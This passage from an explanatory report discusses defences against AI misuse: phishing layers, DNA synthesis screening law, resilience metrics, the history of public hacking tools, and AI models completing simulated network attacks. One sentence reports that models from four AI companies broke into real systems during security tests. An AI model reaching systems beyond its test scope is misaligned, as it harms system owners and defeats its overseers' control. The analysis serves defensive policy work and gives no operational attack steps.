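Narayanan and Kapoor also want to move decisions about individual AI systems closer to the people who use them. They object to giving a chatbot access to someone's web history so that it can judge whether a request is malicious. They think that giving AI systems more data and authority to make them safer could create the power that people fear. A hospital could instead decide for itself which records an AI agent may open and which actions need a doctor's approval.

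This works well for accidents, because the hospital knows its own procedures and wants to avoid harm, but it works badly for misuse if the lowest level is the attacker, who does not want to restrain the model. Someone else must then control it, such as the provider that blocks the request or the targeted hospital. Small organisations may also lack the skill to configure an AI system safely, as Schneier argued about operating systems. They could still choose their provider and keep a way of working without it, while experts elsewhere maintain secure defaults.

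### Buterin's defensive programme

In his essay *My techno-optimism* (2023), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposes spreading defensive technology as widely as possible. He calls the idea d/acc, where "acc" stands for acceleration and "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised or differential. He wants people to speed up technologies that make it easier to protect than to attack, especially those that work without a central authority deciding who deserves protection. His examples include cleaner indoor air to protect against airborne disease, more secure software, and tools that help people judge disputed claims online.

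Much of Buterin's programme avoids the problem with open weights, which is that a powerful AI model helps people attack as well as defend. An air filter protects its owner and is of little use to an attacker, so a government can distribute filters without deciding whom to trust. The programme is therefore most persuasive on defences like these, and gives less guidance on whether to publish a model that could help build both defences and weapons.

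Buterin takes the risk of superintelligence more seriously than Narayanan and Kapoor do, and he accepts that defensive technology may not be enough. In a follow-up essay, *d/acc: one year later* (2025), he supports more liability for AI harms. If that weren't enough, he would consider a way to cut the world's available AI computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two in an emergency. Large AI chips would need weekly approval from three international bodies to keep running, and the bodies could approve only all of the chips or none.

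The all-or-nothing rule is meant to stop the three bodies from favouring one country or company, but any one of them could still withhold approval to gain political leverage, and an attacker could disrupt the approval system. Buterin's emergency control would therefore also be a single point of failure, which he would accept in exchange for time to respond to a dangerous AI system.

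## How societal defences limit harm from AI

Buterin's air filters would reduce how many people a pathogen infected, but they would not stop anyone from making one. Other defences act earlier or later. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) sorts defences by where they interrupt the path from an AI model to damage: a developer builds a capability, people gain access to it, someone uses it in a potentially harmful way, that use causes initial harm, and wider damage follows.

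Nonproliferation restricts the development of AI systems and access to them. Bernardi and colleagues assume that a system has been developed and is accessible, and describe three ways society can then reduce harm. Avoidance makes harmful use less likely, either by withholding something the attacker needs or by making punishment credible. Defence makes harmful use less likely to succeed. Remedy limits the damage after the initial harm.

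Bernardi and colleagues give the example of fabricated videos used to manipulate an election. Avoidance measures include making election interference a crime and having social media companies require new users to prove that they are human, which makes fake accounts harder to create in bulk. The initial harm occurs when the videos lead voters to believe something false. Defences against this include records of where a video came from, tools that detect AI-made content and public awareness campaigns. If the videos mislead voters anyway, the remedies are an open investigation and, in extreme cases, a new election. Bernardi and colleagues offer these measures as illustrations and make no claim about how well they work. A new election may not restore the trust of people who think the first one was stolen.

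### Phishing

In phishing, an attacker sends a message that tricks someone into revealing a password, opening malicious software or sending money. AI models can write such messages cheaply and fluently, and their providers cannot easily refuse, because a request for a polite email about an unpaid invoice is usually innocent. Narayanan and Kapoor use phishing to argue for downstream defences, which protect the target of an attack or the materials it would need, without changing the AI model.

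The recipient's mail service has information that the AI provider lacks. It can check whether a message came from the organisation it names, compare it with known scams, and move suspicious mail to a spam folder. If the message gets through and the recipient clicks on a link, the browser can warn that the website is fraudulent, and a password manager will not offer a saved password at an unfamiliar web address. If the recipient opens an attachment, the operating system can block an untrusted program. If the attacker wants money, a finance department can phone a supplier on a number it already has before changing the supplier's bank details, and the bank can delay an unusual transfer.

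An example with invented numbers shows how these layers combine. Suppose an attacker sends 10,000 messages and mail filters stop 95% of them. Of the 500 people who receive one, 20 (4%) act on it. Browser and system protections stop half of those 20 attempts, and payment checks stop 80% of the remaining ten, so the attacker gets two payments. Now suppose AI lets the attacker send ten times as many messages and doubles the share of recipients who act on them to 8%. With the same defences, the attacker would get 40 payments. Improving the filters to stop 99% of messages would reduce that to eight, and also improving the payment checks to stop 95% of the attempts that reach them would bring it back to two.

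This calculation assumes that each layer's success rate does not depend on what gets past the others. But a carefully researched message to one finance director may defeat several layers at once, because it resembles no known scam and gives the director no reason for suspicion. Bernardi and colleagues consider a similarly targeted attack on a company that holds military secrets. The company could make its employees' contact details harder to find (avoidance) and require a colleague's approval before anyone opens the most sensitive files (defence). It could also keep false documents on its servers, so that a thief could not rely on what he had stolen (remedy).

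### Biological misuse

Avoidance matters more for biological attacks than for phishing, because a single release of a pathogen that spreads between people could be catastrophic. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) also treats attribution, or tracing an attack to its source, as a deterrent, though it would do little to deter an attacker who did not care about being caught.

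Someone with instructions from an AI model for making a harmful biological agent would still need materials and equipment. The Federation of American Scientists' *Securing Cell-Free Biomanufacturing as a Strategic National Capability* (2026) describes controls on DNA synthesis and exports as the main regulatory safeguards against making such agents from scratch. It warns that the authorities lack the information and enforcement capacity to keep up as this becomes technically easier.

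If avoidance fails, disease surveillance can reveal an outbreak while it is still small. Doctors report unusual illnesses, laboratories identify the cause, and public health agencies can test sewage for signs of infection. Early detection matters because infections multiply. If cases double every five days, finding the outbreak 15 days sooner means responding to an eighth as many cases.

Medical countermeasures include vaccines, drugs and protective equipment. If the initial harm is the first infections, a vaccine given beforehand is a defence and a drug given to patients is a remedy. Vaccines and drugs are hard to prepare against a new pathogen, a problem governments faced in the COVID-19 pandemic.

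### How suppliers screen DNA orders

Laboratories routinely buy synthetic DNA by sending a supplier the sequence they want. According to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026), researchers made poliovirus by chemical synthesis in 2002, which showed that the technology could be misused, and by the mid-2000s private groups had written screening software that suppliers could use voluntarily.

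A supplier of synthetic nucleic acids checks both the order and the customer. Software compares the requested sequence with sequences of concern, which are stretches of genetic material linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. If it finds a match, the supplier verifies that the customer has a legitimate use, since vaccine researchers may need the same sequences as an attacker. The supplier keeps a record and reports orders that look illegitimate. Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) lists these steps, along with protecting the supplier's computers, in its guide to the 2024 federal framework. ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, guidance from the US health department, also recommends keeping records of later transfers, so that responsibility extends beyond the first buyer.

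Screening synthetic DNA purchases is a form of avoidance that also restricts access. It is easier to justify than restricting access to a general-purpose AI model because far fewer people buy synthetic DNA, and most of them can readily show why they need it. It also works whether the customer got help from a hosted model, an open-weight model or a textbook.

### What the law requires

OSTP's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024), which the Biden administration issued under its executive order on AI, was meant to "encourage" screening. In January 2026, US companies could still legally sell synthetic DNA without screening the orders, as ARI notes in *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2025* (2026).

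On 5 November 2026 the White House replaced the framework with a stricter policy for recipients of federal life sciences funding. Recipients will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, only from certified suppliers. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that these suppliers must use screening services verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), check their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. Benchtop machines must generally block any job that a verified service has not authorised. An institution that breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and remain ineligible for up to five years.

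The national policy for nucleic acid synthesis screening replaces a system that relied mainly on suppliers' own assurances. NIST will test the screening services, and the health and agriculture departments will publish a list of approved suppliers, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2026). The requirements take full effect in October 2027.

The policy does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals, because the government enforces it through research funding. Some suppliers may choose to screen everyone, but one that serves only private customers has little financial reason to do so. A future president could also revise the policy without Congress.

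California has gone further on equipment, enacting a law on gene synthesis equipment and providers on 30 September 2026 (CalMatters, *AB 1864*, 2026). The May version of the bill barred manufacturers from making or selling benchtop machines in California unless they followed the 2024 federal framework, with some exceptions (California Senate Judiciary Committee, *AB 1864*, 2026).

Congress has not yet passed a nationwide screening requirement. A Senate bill, S. 3741, would direct the Commerce Department to require screening of both orders and customers (Bergeson and Hutton, 2026, *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*). NTI wants Congress to combine it with a House bill and cover every supplier to the US market. The U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act* calls screening a "stopgap" while the government develops broader biosecurity measures.

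*Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) describes parallel efforts in the United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand. Hopkins argues that US rules could spread screening abroad without a treaty, because foreign suppliers want American customers.

### How much of the market is covered, and how well screening works

The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group whose members screen voluntarily, has long estimated that its members hold about 80% of the world's commercial gene synthesis capacity. That estimate is old, and many small suppliers may not screen even if members hold most of the capacity. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, count companies instead of capacity. They aim for more than 80% of companies that provide synthetic DNA or benchtop machines to screen both orders and customers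 by 2030.

They also want 90% of providers to correctly identify sequences of concern in realistic tests. In *Toward AI-resilient screening of nucleic acid synthesis orders*, Wittmann and colleagues tested screening software against proteins that AI tools had redesigned. The software did not detect them reliably, but updates greatly improved its performance. The study shows that developers can repair a defence after AI weakens it, if someone keeps testing it. It does not show how often suppliers' staff make the right decision about a flagged order. Under the new US policy, NIST will test suppliers as well as software.

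Publishing detailed results would help buyers choose careful suppliers, but it could also show attackers which suppliers might let an order through. Monrad and colleagues therefore want policies and disclosures to leave attackers unsure which ones those are. Withholding details makes it harder for the public to judge the system, so government testers need access to the unpublished results.

Biosecurity researchers generally welcomed the November policy. According to 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, Drew Endy of Stanford University sees the move from voluntary to verified screening as real progress. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University considers screening necessary but only one of many tools. She would put more money into vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would also help in a natural pandemic.

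### Measuring resilience

A government that relies on societal defences needs to know whether they are strong enough. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) proposes measuring a country's resilience to AI risks with indicators in three categories. The paper tries the method on Australia, using public data about cyber, chemical and biological risks.

| Category | What it measures | Example from Australia |
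|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | Conditions that expose a society to harm | 30.5% of businesses with ten or more employees reported cyberattacks, against an OECD average of 19.5% |
| Coping capacity | Resources for responding to a shock and recovering from it | Second in the world for disease surveillance and reporting in a 2021 index |
| Adaptive capacity | Longer-term measures that reduce risks or prepare for them | 15% of government bodies met required cybersecurity practices in 2024 |

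The trial identified specific weaknesses, such as problems with medical stockpiles and the lack of DNA screening requirements. But Gandhi and colleagues could not say whether Australia was resilient enough, and gave it no overall score, because they had no definition of adequate resilience and no comparable assessments of other countries.

Some of the indicators are also hard to interpret. A high rate of reported cyberattacks may mean that businesses are poorly defended or that they are good at detecting attacks. Gandhi and colleagues used the number of developers on the software platform GitHub as a stand-in for the number of cybersecurity professionals, though most developers do other work. An emergency plan is weaker evidence of resilience than a timed drill in which a hospital restores its records.

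*Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (Simons, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) adapts the framework to companies that deploy AI agents, which are systems that can plan and carry out tasks with software tools. Its 16 indicators include how much an agent can do without human approval, how quickly someone can stop it, and whether the company repairs the harm it causes. The paper applies them to 21 public documents from Microsoft.

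In its documents, Microsoft wrote most about measures that also suited its business, such as security products, tests of what agents can do, and controls on each agent's identity. It wrote less about emergency shutdown, public incident reports and remedies for people harmed. Simons and colleagues caution that a company may do things it does not publish and may fail to do things it describes. One company also cannot represent an industry. But we would expect this pattern if companies invest most in the forms of resilience they can sell.

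Bengio and colleagues found that efforts to build resilience to AI remain uneven and largely untested. Better indicators would help show where the gaps are. Testing whether a measure reduces harm requires trials, exercises, or comparisons between places that have and have not adopted it.

### Who runs and pays for this work

Governments, companies and charities all contribute to societal defences. Two US research agencies, DARPA for defence and ARPA-H for health, funded efforts to protect infrastructure from cyberattacks before AI tools for finding software flaws became widespread. Anthropic subsidised defensive use of its model through Project Glasswing. DNA suppliers carry out screening, NIST sets the standards, and Sentinel Bio, the philanthropic fund where Monrad and colleagues work, supports efforts to secure the supply chain.

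The November policy makes NIST's duties depend on available funding, and Endy told reporters that the agency had a lot to do in a short time with no certainty of getting the money. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology said that university biosafety officers will also have much more to do.

Bengio and colleagues argue more generally that organisations tend to underinvest in resilience because its benefits spread across society. A DNA supplier, for example, pays for its own screening, but most of the people this protects from a pandemic are not its customers. Climate policy is similarly divided between reducing emissions and preparing for their effects. Bernardi and colleagues cite an OECD estimate that preparation receives 27% of climate finance.

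### Resilience as a competitive advantage

Jackson's RAND paper *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (July 2026) argues that countries and companies have a selfish reason to spend more on managing AI's risks. Their long-run success depends on AI's net benefit, meaning its benefits minus the harm from accidents, misuse and disruption. A country that adopts advanced AI later but handles the risks better could therefore overtake the country that adopted it first.

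Jackson illustrates this with a runner-up whose costs are 5% lower than the leader's. Suppose AI brings each country benefits worth 100 a year, and the runner-up starts three years late. If the leader's costs are 90 a year, it gains 10 a year while the runner-up gains 14.5, and the runner-up catches up in total gains a little less than ten years after the leader started. If the leader's costs are only 20, the yearly gains are 80 and 81, and catching up takes 243 years. Lower costs therefore give a large competitive advantage only if AI causes enough damage to cancel most of its benefits.

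Jackson's illustration holds costs constant for simplicity, but the leader might also use its extra years to improve the technology or learn to control its costs. His argument is still useful because it applies to ordinary accidents as well as catastrophes.

But competition alone will not pay for every defence. Jackson notes that after the 11 September 2001 terrorist attacks, researchers worried that companies would hesitate to protect themselves if a less careful company's failure could still spread to them. The same concern applies to AI agents that act across connected networks. He recommends public education, technical help for companies, and insurance and liability rules that reward precautions. Insurers may struggle to price AI risks, and very large losses could exceed what they can cover, so governments might have to share the cost.

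### Whether resilience shifts costs to the public

Simons and colleagues object that talk of resilience can make a technology's spread seem inevitable and pass responsibility to the people who must adjust to it. For example, an AI company earns money from a model, while hospitals pay for stronger security and schools train staff to recognise fraud. Their study gives the objection some support, since Microsoft's guidance shifted responsibility for safe deployment towards customers.

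FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter in June 2026 asking Congress to require screening of DNA synthesis orders. The direct costs would fall on DNA manufacturers, not AI companies. But leaders of American DNA manufacturers signed too, and they have a commercial reason to want the rule because suppliers that screen orders currently compete with companies that save money by skipping the checks.

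Some of these defences would be worth paying for even without AI, since phishing and pandemics predate language models. Taxpayers already fund public health. The objection is stronger for the additional costs that AI creates, such as updating screening software to recognise AI-designed proteins. Google DeepMind has done some of this kind of work itself. NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes the company's SynthID Bio, a prototype for marking AI-generated protein designs so that DNA suppliers can have more confidence in what they ship. The prototype will help suppliers only if developers of protein-design tools adopt it and someone maintains it.

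The organisation best placed to run a defence does not have to pay for it. A hospital has to keep its own backups, because no AI company can do that from outside, but a government could fund them with a levy on AI revenue. The developer liability that Hendrycks and colleagues propose would work poorly for phishing, because investigators often cannot tell whether a model wrote a message, or which one. A levy does not depend on identifying the model, but it would collect nothing from foreign developers with no revenue in the country, including some that publish open-weight models for free. Taxpayers would still have to cover part of the cost.

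## What happened when hacking tools were made public

Some defences depend on giving defenders the same tools that attackers use. Computer security has decades of experience with this, which Kapoor and Narayanan draw on in their reply to Derek Thompson for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They point out that automated tools have long found software flaws on a scale that people cannot match, and that anyone can download these tools for free. Defenders paid for most of the development and made the tools part of routine testing, which made software safer. Kapoor and Narayanan therefore doubt that language models, which build on these tools, need extraordinary controls.

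They admit that the internet's early years were painful. For a time, 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. More government help with cybersecurity might have reduced the damage.

### The SATAN scanner

On 5 April 1995 the security researchers Dan Farmer and Wietse Venema released SATAN (Security Administrator Tool for Analyzing Networks), a free program that examined computers over a network and listed their weaknesses. Brown (1995) reported in *California biker lets Satan ride out on the Internet* that an industry newspaper had compared the release to "mailing assault rifles to 5,000 random homes". Farmer lost his job at the computer maker Silicon Graphics over the release. According to Farrow's (2014) *Interview with Dan Farmer*, the company would have let him stay if he had cancelled it, limited it to the company's customers or turned SATAN into a company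 product.

Farmer and Venema released SATAN more cautiously than the headlines implied. In *Summary*, Dietz (1995) shared a copy of their release plan with other system administrators. Selected experts received the program on 24 February, 40 days before the public, and selected major sites received it on 15 March. SATAN looked only for well-known problems, which intruders had long exploited, and explained how to fix each one. Farmer and Venema described four levels of testing but left the fourth, which would have broken into systems, out of the program. They had more intrusive tools and chose not to release them.

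The CERT Coordination Center, which helped organisations respond to computer break-ins, examined a test version of SATAN and issued an advisory two days before the public release (CERT/CC's *Security Administrator Tool for Analyzing Networks (SATAN)* (1995)). The release probably added little risk anyway. Christopher Klaus, whose company made a rival scanner, wrote that his scanner had been online for two years and that hackers already had early copies of SATAN.

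Farmer said in 2014 that "the Internet survived", but it is hard to tell whether SATAN made it safer. CERT/CC's *CERT Coordination Center Statistics* show that reported incidents rose by 75% in 1994 and by only 3% in 1995. CERT/CC gave several reasons for the slowdown that were unrelated to SATAN. For example, other response teams were taking some of the reports, and its own staff had become better at recognising when several reports described one incident.

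Some evidence points the other way. CERT/CC's *CERT Summary CS-95:01* (July 1995) describes a large increase in attacks on a common file-sharing system and notes that programs to automate them had become widespread. SATAN checked the same system for weaknesses, but it could not carry out the attacks, and CERT/CC did not link them to SATAN.

SATAN had not caused the disaster its critics predicted, but a survey published 20 months after its release suggests that many organisations ignored the free scanner and its repair instructions. *Conclusions and Recommendations* (Farmer, December 1996) reports on 1,734 computers that hosted the websites of banks, newspapers and other prominent organisations. About 65% had significant weaknesses, and 31% were open to anyone who could type a few simple commands. In a random group of 469 computers, 33% had significant weaknesses. Farmer called these figures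 upper limits because he didn't try to break in.

### Metasploit and fuzzers

Metasploit, which the security researcher HD Moore released in 2003, went further than SATAN by offering a free collection of working exploits, programs that use a flaw to get into a system. Security staff use it to check whether a flaw endangers their network, and a successful test can persuade managers to pay for repairs. Intruders can use the same exploits, but Metasploit has become a standard tool for testing and teaching.

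The closest precedent for AI that finds software flaws is the fuzzer, a program that feeds huge numbers of unexpected inputs to other software and records what makes it fail. Researchers at the University of Wisconsin published the first well-known results in 1990, after crashing between a quarter and a third of the standard Unix programs they tested. In 2016 Google launched OSS-Fuzz, which runs fuzzers continuously on open-source projects for free. By May 2025 it had helped developers find and fix more than 13,000 vulnerabilities in about 1,000 projects. Google has also added language models to its fuzzing tools, an example Narayanan and Kapoor use in their original essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute.

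Fuzzers favour defenders for several reasons. Developers can test a program before they release it, and they usually know its code better than an outsider. OSS-Fuzz reports bugs privately to the developers, so they can fix them before the details become public. A fuzzer also only finds a failure, which an attacker would still have to turn into a working attack.

### Attack tools that escaped their owners

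Cobalt Strike is a commercial product that imitates a skilled intruder so that companies can test their defences. Its owner, Fortra, vets buyers, but criminals have used pirated copies for years, including in the 2021 ransomware attack on Ireland's health service. In 2023 a US court allowed Microsoft, Fortra and a health-industry group to disrupt servers running these copies. The following year, police in several countries got 593 of 690 such servers shut down. Fortra said in 2025 that the number of unauthorised copies in use had fallen by 80% in two years. Enforcement can therefore work even after a tool leaks, but in this case it came late.

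Some of the worst damage came from tools that a government had kept secret. In April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools from the US National Security Agency. A month earlier, Microsoft had released a fix for the most dangerous flaw the tools exploited, but many organisations had not installed it. The WannaCry attack in May and the NotPetya attack in June both used that flaw to spread. The White House put the damage from NotPetya alone at about $10 billion.

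Neither case shows that publishing tools openly is dangerous, because the owners had tried to keep both tools scarce. The cases support Kapoor and Narayanan's claim that restricted technology leaks, but they also count against relying on defenders, since the leaked tools did enormous harm even though a fix was available.

### What publication does to attacks and repairs

In 2010 Ashish Arora and three colleagues used records from CERT/CC and another vulnerability database to study how publishing a software flaw affects how quickly companies patch it. At any given moment, a company was nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch once the flaw was public. The companies apparently responded to pressure from customers or to the greater danger of attack.

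In 2012, Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitraș used records of files downloaded to 11 million computers to study how attackers exploit software flaws. They identified 18 flaws that attackers had used before public disclosure, for an average of 312 days. After disclosure, the number of attacks using these flaws rose by a factor of up to 100,000, exposing far more people.

Both effects can occur together, because publication pushes the supplier to release a patch sooner and also informs attackers who did not know of the flaw. Neither study separates the effect of publishing a working exploit from that of publishing a description, so they provide little evidence about Metasploit specifically. They do suggest that the order of events matters, because most later attacks will fail if users have the patch before the details come out.

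### The offence–defence balance when both sides get faster

It might seem that a tool available to everyone leaves the offence–defence balance unchanged. A small model shows why that can be wrong. Suppose attackers have a constant chance of finding a given flaw each month, a, and defenders have a constant chance, d. After defenders find the flaw, they need r months to write a fix and get users to install it. The chance that attackers find the flaw before the fix is in place is:

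1 − (d / (a + d)) × e^(−a × r)

In this example with invented numbers, attackers would take 60 months on average to find a given flaw, and defenders, who know the code better, would take 20. A new tool then makes both sides ten times faster.

| Situation | Chance that attackers get there first |
|---|---|
| No tool, two-month repair | 27% |
| Both sides have the tool, two-month repair | 46% |
| Both sides have the tool, repair also ten times faster | 27% |
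| Both sides have the tool, two-month repair, defenders start six months early | 3% |

The tool helps attackers in the second row because it speeds up the search for flaws but not their repair. A two-month repair time matters little when attackers need five years to find a flaw, but a great deal when they need six months. Faster repair would restore the original balance, and giving defenders a head start could improve on it. The last row needs a slightly longer formula because attackers begin searching later. The model assumes that defenders repair every flaw within two months of finding it, which would be optimistic for a hospital.

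Public tools have helped defenders most when defenders could test their own systems first, a fix existed, and the fix reached the people at risk. Fuzzing of well-maintained software meets all three conditions. SATAN came with fixes, but many administrators did not apply them. For years, only the National Security Agency could look for the flaw its tools exploited, and the eventual fix did not reach everyone at risk.

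### Whether biology meets the same conditions

Kapoor and Narayanan also apply their analysis to biology. They argue that an attacker with AI's help would still need materials, equipment and practical skill learned by doing, so governments can intervene at those points without controlling AI. This is a good case for downstream defence, but it doesn't show that wider access to biological AI would favour defenders.

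Vulnerabilities to pathogens are harder to fix than vulnerabilities in software. Public health agencies cannot test a population against every pathogen someone might design and then send out an update. Developing a vaccine takes months at best, and health workers then have to give it to people one at a time. In the model above, r would be large, and making discovery faster for everyone would mostly help the attacker.

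Software that screens DNA orders comes closest to meeting the conditions, since its developers could update it to catch more of the proteins AI had redesigned. Kapoor and Narayanan also suggest asking trusted experts to try to misuse AI, so that governments can find the gaps in their defences. Companies have long hired people to attack their networks for the same reason. But only a small group needs access to the model for this, so it is not an argument for releasing the model to everyone.

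An earlier dispute over dangerous information followed the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, when Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have outlawed distributing any bomb-making instructions online. Congress eventually passed a narrower law against knowingly aiding a crime with such instructions. That approach protects innocent publication, but it relies on punishment, which would come too late for the victims of an engineered pandemic.

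### What AI could do by December 2026

In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that two OpenAI models had completed a simulated attack on a much better defended network, Zero Energy, which belongs to an imaginary company doing sensitive research. SpecterOps, a security company, helped AISI build the network, and Britain's cyber defence agency, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), reviewed the design. Unlike earlier test networks, it did not contain a deliberately weak route for models to find.

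The run times and costs come from Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*:

| OpenAI model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The models worked without human help. They formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do on its networks before. AISI had spent five months building Zero Energy and had expected it to stay difficult for much longer.

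Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) gives the fullest account of the test conditions. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. The network had automated security controls but no staff watching for intruders, so the test could not show whether the models would escape detection. A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended, as if an attacker already had a foothold, though they had no passwords. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users. The models also had no internet access, which made the task harder. AISI considers the result a lower bound on what the models can do.

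Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes challenges in which models look for unknown flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges and 39% of the hard ones, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14% and 17%. Neither model solved any at the highest level of difficulty.

OpenAI rates a model's cyber ability as "Critical" if the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and build working exploits for them without human help. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal. OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 Astra this rating, and AISI considers its own results consistent with it. The public version has safeguards, and only approved security users can get a more permissive version.

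Criminals have so far used AI in less sophisticated ways. On 24 November the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers were combining cheap open-weight models, or illegally resold access to hosted ones, with software built to test defences. The FBI warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups were using one such program, Artex. The misuse resembles that of Cobalt Strike, except that an AI model now does much of the operator's work.

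The NCSC found that these attacks exploited no new kinds of weakness, were easy to detect, and would nearly all have failed against an organisation that followed standard security advice. That supports Kapoor and Narayanan's emphasis on ordinary defences. But the NCSC also warned that later attack software might be harder to detect.

Defenders have also been finding flaws much faster. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reports that developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in October. In early November, officials had not yet seen a corresponding rise in exploitation. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the NCSC's later report, because attackers can use AI to search for old weaknesses that an organisation never fixed.

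### Whether an automated attacker is still a testing tool

GPT-6.2 Astra can carry out a whole attack, but a company could still use it much as earlier companies used SATAN or Cobalt Strike, by running it against its own network and fixing the weaknesses it found. At a few hundred dollars a run, even a small organisation could afford to test regularly.

An automated attacker requires less skill from its user than earlier hacking tools did. SATAN produced a list of vulnerabilities and a fuzzer produces a crash, but someone with skill had to turn these into an attack. Nathan Lambert's reassurance that exploiting a flaw is only one step of an attack weakens as models take over the other steps. An automated attacker can therefore let more people do serious damage, and let those who already could work faster.

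The repairs are also harder to distribute. When a fuzzer finds a flaw in a web browser, the supplier can write one fix and send it to every user. But an intruder's route through a particular company may depend on a reused password, an employee with too much access or a badly configured server, and no supplier can fix those problems for everyone. Even AISI, when building a network it meant to be secure, made a configuration error that gave the models extra access.

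Attackers can also give an AI system more freedom than defenders can. Dave Chismon, a senior technologist at the NCSC, made this argument in September, as reported by Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. An attack either works or fails, which gives an automated system a clear signal to learn from. Defence often has no such signal, and a mistaken repair can shut down the business it was meant to protect, so a person has to approve each important action. Chismon expects attackers to benefit more for now. He advises organisations to start with low-risk uses of AI, such as summarising threat reports, and to keep improving their security by traditional means.

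This is a serious problem for the precedent, though less so for software developers than for the organisations that run the software. A developer can let AI search a test copy of a program for flaws without endangering anyone, whereas a hospital has to repair systems that patients depend on.

Even security tests of AI models can now cause harm. Martin reports that in the summer of 2026, models from four leading AI companies got into real systems during security tests, mostly by simple methods such as using exposed login details. A fuzzer, by contrast, tests the program its operator gives it and doesn't look for another way to reach a goal.

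Farmer and Venema could publish their scanner without the part that would have broken into systems. The provider of a hosted model can attempt something similar by blocking attacks while allowing ordinary security work. The developer of an open-weight model cannot reliably do this, because users can remove the safeguards and attacks require the same abilities as security work. The history of public hacking tools therefore supports publishing specialised tools that find flaws much more strongly than it supports publishing a general model that can carry out a whole attack.

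Defenders may not have long before someone publishes an open-weight model that matches GPT-6.2 Astra in cyber ability. OpenAI released Astra in mid-November 2026, so if open-weight models continue to trail by four to seven months, an equivalent would appear between March and June 2027. AISI cautioned in its July study that the lag it measured did not predict whether open-weight models would reproduce the latest jumps by frontier models. But Kimi K3.1 Pro has since matched Claude Mythos 5, which suggests that they can.

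## Why defences are adopted slowly

Attackers can usually put a new AI capability to use sooner than the organisations they attack. A criminal needs a model and a list of targets. A hospital that wants the same model for defence has to find money in its annual budget, test the tool on systems that patients depend on, train staff and schedule the installation. The hospital has good reason to be careful. When a faulty CrowdStrike update crashed computers in 2024, hospitals postponed appointments, whereas an attacker whose program crashes can try again.

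Kapoor and Narayanan concede in their reply for the Knight First Amendment Institute that attackers can skip organisational adoption, so gradual diffusion is less reassuring about security than about jobs. The obstacles that give workers time to adjust to AI also delay a water utility that wants to use it for defence.

### From discovery to installation

Several people have to act before a software fix protects anyone. Someone finds a flaw and reports it, and the developers confirm it, write a fix and release it. Companies that include the software in their own products then package the fix, and each owner installs it. Some old systems never receive it.

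AI has sped up the discovery of vulnerabilities, putting more pressure on the people who handle reports. *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (Daubois, 2026) describes the effect on PHP, a free programming language that many websites run on. Between 1 July and mid-October, its security team published 15 vulnerabilities and closed 106 other reports because they were duplicates, did not describe vulnerabilities or could not be reproduced. The team still had a backlog, and ruling out a false report can take as long as confirming a real one.

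Writing the fix often takes weeks. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, found that suppliers took 52 days on average to fix the flaws it reported in 2021, down from about 80 in 2018. Most of those suppliers were large companies, and volunteers can be much slower. By November 2026, open-source maintainers were known to have patched only 12% of the flaws that Anthropic had reported to them.

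Installing fixes adds delay. Verizon's 2024 review of data breaches found that organisations took about 55 days to repair half of the critical flaws on a US government list of flaws that attackers were exploiting. The 2025 edition found that, over the year, organisations fully repaired only about 54% of the flaws in devices on the edge of a network, such as firewalls, with a median time of 32 days.

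Attackers have sped up more than defenders. The security company Mandiant estimated that the average time between the release of a fix for a software flaw and attackers exploiting that flaw fell from 63 days in 2018–19 to five days in 2023. It has probably fallen further, since models such as GLM-5.3 can now turn a published fix into a working attack.

A simple formula, similar to the earlier model of delay, shows what this means for defenders. If organisations repair half of their remaining vulnerable systems every h days, the share still open after t days is:

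share open = 2^(−t/h)

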